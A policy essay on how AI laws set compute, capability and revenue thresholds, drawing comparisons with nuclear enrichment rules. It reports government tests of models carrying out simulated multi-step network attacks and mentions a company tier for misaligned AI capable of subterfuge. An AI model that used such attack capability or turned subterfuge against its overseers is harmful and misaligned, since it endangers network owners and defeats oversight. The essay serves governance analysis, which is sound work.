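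They have different outsiders in mind. Heim and Koessler are thinking of cloud companies that rent out chips, which can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model. A university researcher can't see that usage but can often put questions to a released model. Both checks have gaps. A developer that trains in its own data center has no outside provider to confirm its figures. A researcher who downloads a model's weights can count its parameters, the adjustable values set in training, but can't estimate compute without also knowing how much data the model was trained on.

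*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared three jurisdictions, including the EU and the United States, and found that all relied on developers' self-reported compute. None had an independent technical way to confirm the figures or to find training runs that a developer had not disclosed. A legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP is stated as exactly as one of 20 percent enrichment, but regulators currently have no equivalent of the samples inspectors use to check enrichment.

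#### Regulating the company instead

Revenue avoids these measurement problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue more generally in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. The California working group, however, warned against ordinary measures of company size. The Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small organisation can build a very influential model, and even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by headcount. Such measures could also cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

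California's law largely avoids covering those bystanders, because it applies its revenue test only to companies that have started to train a frontier model. But a company with little revenue stays out of the "large" class even if its model is very capable. This makes sense as a way to spare small companies paperwork they cannot afford, but much less sense as a way to identify dangerous models.

### The case for compute as a first filter

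In 2024 Heim and Koessler argued that training compute was the most suitable metric for identifying general-purpose models that deserve a regulator's attention. They start from scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute make smaller errors on their training task. Smaller errors tend to go with greater capability, which tends to bring greater risk because people can misuse the model for more dangerous purposes and rely on it in more important settings. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these relationships is loose.

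The practical advantages of measuring compute are easier to defend. Large training runs are expensive, so developers work out beforehand how much compute they will need. An Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so a thousand of them running at full speed would take about a year to reach the EU's threshold. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that compute for the final training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26. Most academics and start-ups cannot afford that, so they stay below the threshold without any special exemption. Using less compute with the same methods also generally produces a weaker model, whereas a developer might be able to lower a model's benchmark score without reducing its ability.

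*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, lists much the same advantages. It recommends treating a compute threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and providing a way to update the threshold. It adds that even where no threshold exists, a court could treat compute as one indication that a developer should have foreseen some harm.

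If compute serves only as a filter, crossing the threshold should have limited consequences. Heim and Koessler would require notification, model tests and risk assessments at that point, along with some precautions that a developer could drop if the tests found little danger. More burdensome and lasting requirements would depend on the test results. They compare this to ecological risk assessment in the United States, where officials first check whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration and study it thoroughly only if it does. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds on similar grounds. If a company only has to register a model that crosses the threshold, a false alarm means some unnecessary paperwork.

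A regulator that stops using compute thresholds still needs a way to decide which models to test. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 reply to critics, argued that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would ruin many start-ups and mostly waste effort. It also argued that the other proposed filters were worse than compute. The number of users, for instance, is known only after release, when it may be too late.

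Testing models that exceed a compute threshold is a good answer to the complaint that such thresholds catch harmless models, because the tests can clear them. It helps much less with dangerous models below the threshold. Nobody has to test those, so the danger may go unnoticed until someone is harmed.

### Hooker's case against compute

Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) concluded that existing compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker then headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of an AI developer. She found that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other figure. The 10^26 threshold came from a US executive order that President Trump later revoked. No deployed model met it in July 2024, so it did not cover models already in public use that had known problems.

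Her main evidence is that small models often beat large ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with only 4.5 percent as many parameters. This is indirect evidence about compute thresholds, because training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters, and a small model trained on a lot of data can use more compute than its size suggests. The comparison still shows that better data and methods can make up for a large difference in scale.

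Hooker also showed that FLOP are hard to count consistently. Some models consist of many specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for any one input. The rules did not specify whether a developer should count the FLOP used to train every expert or only those in use, though Hooker would count them all. It was also unclear how to treat a product that passes its work through several models, each below the threshold.

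A single compute threshold also affects different kinds of models unequally. Models for code or biology typically need less compute, while each additional language a model covers tends to require more, so such a threshold may burden developers serving many languages most. The executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. At least one model soon exceeded it sixfold without appearing clearly more dangerous than earlier models.

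She also objects that two models with equal compute fall into the same class even if only one has had safety training. This objection has more force for a model that stays on its developer's servers than for one whose weights anyone can download, because, as Klyman and Piliero pointed out, fine-tuning can cheaply remove the guardrails.

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer that draws on Hooker's essay, distinguishes the gap between compute and capability from the gap between capability and risk. It contrasts AI with medicine, where doctors use a birth-weight threshold because clear evidence links low weight to harm. Capability tests would close only the gap between compute and capability. How much harm a capable model does would still depend on who can use it and how well society is defended.

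Hooker recommended replacing the fixed figure with a threshold that moves each year to a set percentile of the models released, together with an index of several performance measures. The percentile would keep the threshold from becoming outdated, but it would fail California's first test, because a developer could not know before training how its model would rank against the others released that year.

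Heim and Koessler thought Hooker's essay lacked nuance about what compute thresholds were meant to do. But Hooker objects to compute as the sole indicator of risk, and Heim and Koessler agree that it should not be used alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. The two sides disagree about whether such a loose measure is good enough to decide which models to examine at all.

### What later work adds

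Research since 2024 is most relevant to the models that a training-compute threshold misses. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), such a threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored computing clusters and models trained below the threshold are not dangerous.

*Small models, big threats* (2026) gives reason to doubt the condition about smaller models. The paper estimates the compute needed for several harmful campaigns using small models and for a set of common business and academic tasks. Every ordinary task needed more compute than any of the harmful campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also disrupt ordinary work. These results show that lowering a compute threshold would not address every danger it misses, but because the paper studied controls on access to computing in general, they do not show that a model just under 10^25 FLOP could cause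 a catastrophe.

Deciding which compute to count has also become harder. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, the main large run, because later fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute. Developers have since added long periods of training in step-by-step reasoning. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reported that compute for this stage had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training, and could soon make up most of the total.

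California's definition includes this later training, but that solves only part of the problem. Epoch AI notes that an operation spent on reasoning may add more capability than one spent on pre-training. If so, two models with the same total number of operations could differ greatly in what they can do. Similarly, an inspector who knows the mass of a uranium sample can conclude little from it without knowing the enrichment.

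Companies and researchers also disagree about which work counts toward the total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) agrees with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that developers should be able to use reasonable approximations, but objects that the forum's other guidelines would let them omit substantial parts of the development process. The choice of counting rule barely affects the result for uranium, but it could decide whether the law applies to a model near the threshold.

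Even so, most experts have not abandoned compute altogether. The California working group received more than 60 responses to its draft. Those that discussed compute thresholds disagreed about whether to keep them, but all acknowledged significant flaws. The group strengthened its criticism in the final version, concluding that regulators should not use compute alone and that compute may work best as a cheap initial filter. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls compute thresholds a "useful pre-screen" but notes that existing ones don't count the computation performed when people use a model.

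### Giving each threshold its own job

The scheme from Koessler and colleagues uses all three quantities, with compute as the filter, capability as the trigger and risk as a guide. Risk estimates are the least reliable of the three, but they provide a common unit. Expected deaths or economic losses can describe both a cyberattack and an epidemic, so a drafter can try to set the cyber and biology thresholds at the same level of danger. Without such a unit, a company may unknowingly tolerate far more risk in one field than in another.

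Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could cause a disaster and paid less attention to how likely that was. A risk limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever its model does is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low risk estimate. For now, Koessler and colleagues would let risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them.

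*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a way to put misuse risks on a common scale. Analysts choose representative scenarios for each field and separate the harm expected without AI from the additional harm AI makes possible. They then pick indicators of capability, such as benchmark scores, and use them to set values in the risk model. Errors in those scores therefore affect the risk estimate. The estimate can also change while the AI model stays the same, for instance if more criminals gain access to the model or hospitals improve their defences.

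Under this division of work, models below the compute threshold still go untested. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this gap. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, though the provider can contest this. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its test results or a reach of at least 10,000 registered business users, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that the numerical thresholds miss.

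California's definition of a frontier model has no second route of this kind. A model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer falls outside it, whatever testers find. The state could keep compute as the automatic trigger and add a power to examine a model below the threshold when there is specific evidence of a dangerous capability. Developers under the threshold would be less certain whether the law covers their models, so it would need to specify what counts as evidence.

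## Deciding whether there is a jump for the line to mark

Enrichment, training compute and most test scores are continuous scales. Two uranium samples that differ by a hundredth of a percentage point, or two training runs that differ by a few operations, can therefore fall into different legal classes. A drafter can defend such a threshold in two ways. One is to argue that the danger rises abruptly at that point on the scale. The other is to argue that a clear threshold is worth having even if the danger rises smoothly, because people can agree on it, tell in advance which side they are on, and enforce it.

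Anyone who claims there is a jump has to show where it is. A line justified by its clarity could go in several places, but its supporters have to show that the benefits outweigh the drawback of treating nearly identical cases differently.

### The cost of an abrupt rule

The law professor Adam Kolber distinguishes smooth laws from bumpy ones in *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014) and again in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016). A law is smooth if a gradual change in the facts leads to a gradual change in the legal result, as turning a dimmer gradually brightens a room. It is bumpy if such a change sometimes has no effect and sometimes a dramatic one, as with an ordinary light switch. Arkansas, for example, can add ten years to the sentence of someone who sells drugs within 1,000 feet of a school. Sellers 100 and 900 feet away face the same possible increase, but a seller 1,001 feet away gets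 no extra time.

Kolber objects that bumpy laws round each case to the nearest available outcome, and the rounding error can be years in prison. Compute thresholds also round. The EU presumes that models trained on 1.1 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^25 FLOP both pose systemic risk, but makes no such presumption about a model trained on 0.9 × 10^25.

A relationship can also seem to jump because someone has left out a relevant fact. Hafstad's 1954 export scheme was partly smooth, because his cap on amounts fell as enrichment rose. Later officials revived only the abrupt part, the 20 percent line.

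Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, adds that nobody can choose a sensible cut-off without knowing what it is for. He imagines a hundred women lined up by height and someone who has to say where "tall" begins. That question has a good answer only if "tall" serves some purpose, such as picking out who can reach a certain shelf or play professional basketball. Similarly, nobody can sensibly say how much compute makes a model "frontier" before deciding what frontier developers must do. Those duties also determine how serious a mistake is. Under a bumpy law, a line slightly out of place can produce a badly wrong result, so heavier duties call for better evidence about where the line belongs.

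Drafters can make some AI duties smoother, for example with a fee that rises with training compute or a rule that requires more hours of testing for larger models. Other duties are all-or-nothing, such as notifying the regulator before a training run. Kolber accepts that some bumpiness may be justified because it makes cases easier to decide, limits officials' discretion and gives people fair notice.

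### What a clear line is worth without a jump

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as "do not drive above 60 miles per hour", from standards, such as "do not drive at an unsafe speed". In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes them by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule means before anyone acts, while a court or official decides what a standard means afterwards. Rules usually take more effort to create, but standards usually take more effort to use, because people have to work out what they require and adjudicators have to apply them to past conduct. If people can easily learn what a rule requires, they are more likely to act as the law intends than they would under a standard.

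Kaplow's reasoning gives mixed support to a compute threshold. Few companies train models near 10^26 FLOP, so a regulator could judge each of them individually under a standard. But thousands of smaller developers also need to know that the law does not cover them, and a numerical threshold lets them check this with almost no effort. Timing also favours a rule. A court can decide after a crash that a driver was going too fast, but by the time it decides that a developer should not have released a model's weights, the copies cannot be recalled.

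Kolber points out that choosing between a rule and a standard is separate from choosing between a smooth law and a bumpy one. A 60-mile-per-hour limit is a rule whether the penalty is a flat $100 or $10 for each mile per hour over it. A drafter of AI law can combine the options in four ways, as these invented examples show.

| | Bumpy consequences | Smooth consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Every model above 10^26 FLOP needs a full risk assessment | A regulator's fee rises with each additional FLOP |
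| Standard | Nobody may release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | A careless developer pays damages that rise with the degree of carelessness |

Clear lines also help people coordinate. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) asked how enemies who are barely speaking can keep a war limited. He thought they needed a focal point, an option that each side picks because it expects the other to pick it too. He proposed an experiment in which people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons and win a prize only if they all write the same one. He predicted that those who chose simple, qualitative limits, such as no use at all, would find others who had written the same thing, while those who specified a weapon size or a number of miles would find few or none. Schelling saw that people can draw a line anywhere on a continuous scale, which makes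 any particular place hard to justify.

This is a weaker objection to numerical thresholds than it first appears. Schelling was writing about limits that enemies had to find without an explicit agreement, whereas legislators can publish a figure and negotiate over it. He also allowed that a parallel of latitude can serve as a limit if nothing more obvious is available. The 20 percent line on uranium became widely accepted in roughly this way, through decades of use.

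Compute thresholds have so far been less successful as focal points. Powers of ten are easy to remember, and people playing Schelling's game with FLOP counts would probably write one down, but they might choose different ones, as the EU and the American states did.

#### How a clear line loses its authority

In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) describes how the line against using nuclear weapons grew stronger over time. In 1964 President Johnson spoke of "19 peril-filled years" in which no nation had used them, and treated that record as a reason to continue. Schelling also describes how such lines can weaken. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, wanted to remove the taboo, and Schelling suggests that someone in his position might try to break a barrier where little was at stake so that it would not be in the way later. The decisive objection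 to proposals to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions was that even useful explosions would accustom the world to nuclear explosions in general.

An AI regulator could weaken a threshold in the same way if it often excused harmless models just above it. This isn't a problem if crossing the threshold only triggers an examination, because the system is meant to excuse models that pass. But if the threshold marks something no developer may do, each exception gives other developers more reason to ask for one.

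### The claim that nuclear weapons are binary and AI is continuous

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that the strategic value of nuclear weapons is binary, because even the oldest and crudest weapon has enormous consequences for international politics. Early versions of aircraft carriers, machine guns and electricity never had this effect, and the commentary groups AI with these technologies because its value depends on how well it performs. Klyman and Piliero make the related point that AI differs from nuclear weapons partly because its advantages do not plateau.

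This seems broadly right about the strategic value of today's AI, but it doesn't show that AI thresholds are a mistake. In the nuclear case, the binary event is getting a weapon, and inspectors apply the 20 percent line to material well before that happens. The line began as a compromise and marks no physical jump. Nuclear safeguards therefore use a sharp line on a continuous scale to warn of an abrupt event further along it.

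The special status of nuclear weapons is also not entirely physical. Schelling notes in his lecture that by the end of the Eisenhower administration the smallest nuclear weapons overlapped in power with the largest conventional ones. Some military planners therefore saw no reason to treat the small ones differently, but the taboo covered them anyway. Schelling concludes that nuclear weapons are unique largely because people perceive them as unique. His account is compatible with the one in AI Frontiers, since his is about using nuclear weapons and the other is about acquiring them. But his history shows that people can create and maintain an all-or-nothing distinction where engineers see a continuum.

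The commentary makes an exception for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Such a breakthrough could have a binary effect by giving its creator a lasting advantage over everyone else. The commentary calls the idea ambiguous and unproven, and says AI already has strategic value without superintelligence.

If that exception is a real possibility, though, AI could be more like uranium than the commentary suggests. Capability might rise smoothly and still lead to an abrupt event, and a useful threshold would have to come before that event, at a point where nothing dramatic happens. Drafters would have less guidance than Hafstad, who could at least start from a technical judgment about 10 percent. No laboratory can name a level of AI capability that is safely short of superintelligence. A lasting lead also depends on how far behind the rivals are, which can't be measured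 by testing a single model.

The commentary's other objections to the nuclear model include AI's wide range of uses and the lack of a scarce input as controllable as enriched uranium. They concern whether an international control regime could work, and they are independent of the claim about continuity.

### How steady progress can produce abrupt results

An AI system that improves gradually at each step of a task can suddenly become able to complete the whole task. Suppose a task has 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and success at one step does not affect the chances at the next. If the system succeeds at each step with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*^50. The table compares this with a 10-step task.

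| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing 10 steps | Chance of completing 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 35 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 95 percent | 60 percent | 8 percent |
| 99 percent | 90 percent | 60 percent |

On the shorter task, progress looks fairly even. On the longer one, raising per-step reliability from 90 to 95 percent makes little noticeable difference, but raising it from 95 to 99 percent turns a system that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds. The curve is continuous, but it is so steep that a regulator who watched only completed tasks would have little warning.

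Real tasks differ from this simple model in ways that matter for a threshold. For example, a system that notices a failed step may be able to try again. With one independent retry at each step, a success rate of 90 percent per step rises to 99 percent, and the chance of completing 50 steps rises from 0.5 percent to 60 percent, with no change to the underlying AI model. Software that lets an AI model check and repeat its work can therefore have as much effect as a better model.

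Repeating the whole task has the opposite effect on the curve. Someone who can make 200 independent attempts, each with a 0.5 percent chance of success, has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so the danger is already considerable when the completion rate looks negligible. The jump is clearest where a single failure ends the effort, for instance because it alerts the defenders.

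A drafter who thinks a harm has this structure should ask testers to report the success rate for individual steps as well as for the whole task. The drafter can then set the threshold at the point where the completion rate is still low but about to climb. A threshold based only on completed tasks would have to be triggered by very few successes to give the same warning.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

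Researchers have argued about a similar pattern in language models since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities". These are abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the typical case, in which models do no better than chance on a task, such as multi-step reasoning, until they reach a certain scale, and do much better beyond it. Such findings seemed to show the kind of jump that could justify a compute threshold.

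In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the suddenness might be a mirage created by how researchers scored the answers. Many tests give credit only for exactly right answers, so a model that gets nine digits of a ten-digit sum correct scores the same as one that gets none. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general mechanism. A model's underlying score improves smoothly, but the test counts success only when that score passes a fixed level, so the results appear to jump. Scores that give partial credit, such as the probability a model assigns to each correct piece of the answer, often rise smoothly with scale.

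Later studies support parts of both positions. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes work by Du and colleagues in which the jumps persisted under smoother scores, which suggests that some of them reflect how models learn. The survey also covers a 2025 study by Sun and Wang, who argued that most evidence for sharp jumps comes from a handful of flagship models. They found the classic sharp transition in none of the twelve benchmarks they examined, and called the pattern they saw "gradual emergent abilities".

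*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise holds that general capability tends not to jump, and that dramatic jumps are rare even on single tasks. Most reported jumps were no larger than 50 percentage points. The paper adds that smooth growth can look like a jump when researchers test only five models across an enormous range of scale, because they haven't tested the scales in between.

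Some jumps have little to do with scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of models improving sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Anyone who plotted performance against model size without considering the prompting method would have misread the cause, an error similar to the one Kolber warns about when inputs are missing. The report adds that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are.

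For a drafter, this dispute is mainly about forecasting. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a suitable score can give useful warning that an ability is coming, but the consequences may still arrive suddenly. When an attack does harm only if every step works, whether a model completes it is a good measure of the harm, even though it is a poor measure of the model's progress. Many attacks do some harm before they are complete. An intruder, for example, can steal files long before gaining control of a whole network.

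Studying the inner workings of models might be another way to get advance notice. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a capability may appear suddenly even though the mechanisms behind it develop gradually. A model can develop a general method for a task while it still relies on memorised answers, and its performance improves sharply when it switches to the general method. Tests on partly trained versions of a model therefore offer limited assurance about the finished one. In principle, researchers who could see the general method forming would know earlier that a jump was likely.

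### What testers found in 2025 and 2026

Much of the best recent evidence comes from cybersecurity, where testers can break a task into steps and count them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found steady and fast improvement up to 2025. It reports that models completed 9 percent of its apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and 50 percent by 2025. By then it had also tested the first model able to complete tasks meant for experts with more than ten years of experience.

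AISI also built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, it compared models on a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. The average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. No model finished all the steps, and the best single run reached step 22.

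In April 2026 a model completed the whole simulation for the first time. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model, when the testers allowed larger budgets. The average rose by a little over a third, while the share of attempts that completed the attack rose from zero to three in ten.

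A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It also completed, in 3 of 10 attempts, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before. If steps are equally difficult and independent, finishing a 32-step task 3 times in 10 implies a success rate of about 96 percent per step, and 6 times in 10 implies about 98 percent. An improvement of about two percentage points per step could therefore be enough to double the completion rate. The real steps differ in difficulty, however, and with only ten attempts, chance may explain part of the difference.

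AISI tracks the longer trend by estimating the length of task a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. One reason was that Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so the tests could no longer measure the limit of its ability.

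The institute nevertheless called the April results some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI saw them as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. The two descriptions are consistent if general skills improved quickly and long tasks magnified the improvement.

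It is less certain how far the jump extends to real-world danger. The simulated corporate networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who accused Anthropic of exaggerating and pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. That comparison is weak evidence against a jump, since two companies can make the same advance within weeks of each other, but it is better evidence that the danger is not limited to one model.

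The results give a drafter some reason to expect steep rises in particular dangerous abilities, but they do not show how much training compute produces those rises. AISI found that the number of steps a model completed kept growing as testers raised its token budget, by up to 59 percent between 10 million and 100 million tokens. A training-compute threshold does not count that extra computation. Evidence of a jump therefore supports a capability threshold better than a compute threshold, and a drafter who sets a line at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP has to justify it by the practical value of a clear rule.

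## Setting tiers and attaching duties to them

Nuclear regulators set security tiers by combining uranium's enrichment with other facts, such as its quantity, and attach duties to each tier. Enrichment alone is not enough to decide how heavily a site must guard its uranium. A few grams of HEU in a laboratory can have the same grade as a large store at a fuel plant, but a thief would gain far more from the store. Drafters of AI rules likewise need to combine capability with other facts when they set tiers.

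### The nuclear protection table

The IAEA advises governments on guarding nuclear material in its *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), better known as INFCIRC/225. A table in it sorts material into three categories by element, quantity and, for uranium, enrichment band. Category I material gets the strictest protection. The listed amounts are for material that has not been irradiated in a reactor. The NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110* reproduces the table in American rules on nuclear exports and imports.

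| Material | Categories open to it | How quantity decides |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | I, II and III | Reaches Category I at a smaller amount than HEU |
| Uranium at 20 percent or more (HEU) | I, II and III | Reaches Category I at two and a half times the plutonium amount |
| Uranium from 10 to under 20 percent | II and III | Reaches Category II at twice the amount that puts HEU in Category I |
| Enriched uranium under 10 percent | III only | Enters Category III at the amount that puts the band above it in Category II |

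The weights for uranium refer to the U-235 in it. The same amount of U-235 can therefore be Category III in ordinary power-reactor fuel, Category II in fuel enriched to 15 percent, and Category I in HEU. A larger quantity can make up for lower enrichment, but no amount of uranium enriched below 20 percent reaches Category I. Lyman wants to change this rule for HALEU.

The table also has a line at 10 percent, the level that Hafstad in 1954 considered safe in any quantity. The IAEA's safeguards classes have no line there. Inspecting uranium and guarding it require different distinctions, so officials use different tiers for each.

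The duties are set separately from the categories. The NRC's *Appendix E to Part 73* lists the duties for storage during international transport, reprinted from an annex to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. Category III material must be kept in an area with controlled access. Category II material needs constant surveillance by guards or electronic devices, and a physical barrier around it. Category I adds vetting of everyone who has access, and guards in close contact with a response force. This separation lets governments tighten the guarding without reopening the argument over which material is worse.

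According to DFAT, the drafters of the convention took the treaty's table from an early revision of INFCIRC/225, an advisory document, and the two texts have tended to evolve in step.

### Tiers in EU and state law

The EU's AI Act has two main tiers for general-purpose models. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model's weights under a free licence are exempt from some of these duties.

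A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to belong to the upper tier. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue in the notification that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk, but it must prove this, and the Commission decides. Providers in the upper tier must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on. Upper-tier models are not exempt from these duties if they are released under a free licence.

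California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act also has two tiers, but it separates them by revenue. Any developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP must publish basic facts about each new frontier model when releasing it. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before counts as a large frontier developer. It must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and regularly send the state its assessments of risk from internal use. New York and Illinois use the same compute and revenue thresholds, but other details vary. New York, for instance, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

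Three hypothetical developers illustrate how the thresholds combine. Each offers its model in both the EU and California, and each compute figure is for the developer's largest training run.

| Developer | Training compute | Revenue last year | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $2 billion | Presumed systemic risk | Large frontier developer, with all duties |
| Birch | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $50 million | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier developer, with basic duties |
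| Cedar | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | $20 billion | Presumed systemic risk | Outside the law |

EU law treats the three alike unless one of them rebuts the presumption. Cedar has the best chance of doing so because its model used the least compute, but it would still have to present evidence specific to that model.

In California, Alder and Birch could have built identical models, and only Alder would have to publish a safety framework. Birch is a realistic company. Its training run would have cost about $140 million at the prices Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, nearly three times its revenue, so investors must have paid for it. Revenue can be very low in the years when a company spends most on training. The revenue test also lags, so if Birch's model became a great success in February, the company would stay in the lower class until the next January.

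Cedar has no duties under this California law, although it could easily afford to comply with all of them. That would remain true even if better algorithms made its model as capable as Alder's. If Cedar then began a training run planned to exceed 10^26 FLOP, it would immediately enter the top tier. It would skip the middle tier, which applies only to companies of Birch's size, and those companies cannot enter the top tier.

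In the nuclear table, quantity and enrichment both measure the hazard, since a larger stock of uranium is more dangerous, and more of one can offset less of the other. California's second variable, revenue, instead measures whether a developer can bear the cost of compliance. A developer must pass both of California's thresholds to reach the top class, so each threshold can only narrow that class. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, which can only add models to the upper tier.

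A closer AI counterpart to the nuclear table would assign tiers based on both a model's tested capability and how widely its developer distributes it. A model that substantially helps novices make a biological weapon might belong in the top tier however few people use it. A weaker model might fall in the middle tier if the developer publishes its weights and in the bottom tier if users can reach it only through a monitored service. Such a table would track harm better than compute and revenue do, but would be somewhat less predictable.

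### Company capability tiers

California's law requires Alder to have a framework but lets the company decide which capabilities call for which safeguards. The state's compute and revenue thresholds thus determine which companies must set their own capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, serves as its framework under the California act and as a summary of its safety policy under the EU's code of practice. OpenAI also keeps an older, voluntary framework that does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

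The voluntary policies of the three leading American developers contain the following tiers.

| Company and tier | What places a model in it | What the company plans or requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using catastrophic chemical or biological weapons | Filters on dangerous requests, access controls, attack testing and security against theft |
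| Anthropic, novel weapons | Ability to replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind | At least the same protections over more uses, and advice to policymakers |
| Anthropic, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Heavy reliance on the system, broad access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge | A published account of its abilities, tendencies, monitoring and risk |
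| Anthropic, automated research | Ability to replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress | Logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments and outside review |
| OpenAI, High | A significant increase in an existing route to severe harm | Safeguards before release, and security controls during development |
| OpenAI, Critical | A qualitatively new route to severe harm | Safeguards during development, and a halt until the company has specified them |
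| Google DeepMind, Tracked | A risk of significant but not severe harm | A risk assessment and proportionate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, Critical | A heightened risk of severe harm if nothing is done | The same, plus a safety case and a recommended level of security |

The entries come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

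Google DeepMind's scheme is the most like the nuclear table. It sets separate thresholds for each hazard but assigns them all security levels from one scale, borrowed from the research organisation RAND. Similarly, plutonium and HEU reach Category I at different weights but then need the same protection. The critical thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation all require a strengthened form of RAND's level 2. Models that substantially accelerate AI research require level 3, and models that could replace any Google team working on AI capabilities require level 4.

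Google DeepMind added its tracked levels in April 2026. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, since updated) explains that these levels help the company notice less extreme risks sooner. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the addition but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little external accountability.

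#### Why Anthropic gave up fixed levels

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy used a single scale, matching each capability level to a set of required safeguards called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic dismantled its ladder of levels in stages. In 2024 it stopped using the levels to label models and kept them only for safeguards. In 2025 it dropped a commitment to define tests for each level in advance, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model's biology skills can require a set of precautions when its research skills require none. In February 2026 the company gave up fixed lists of controls for future capabilities, describing them as "overly rigid". It now asks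 what a developer would have to argue, and about which attackers, to show that the risk is low.

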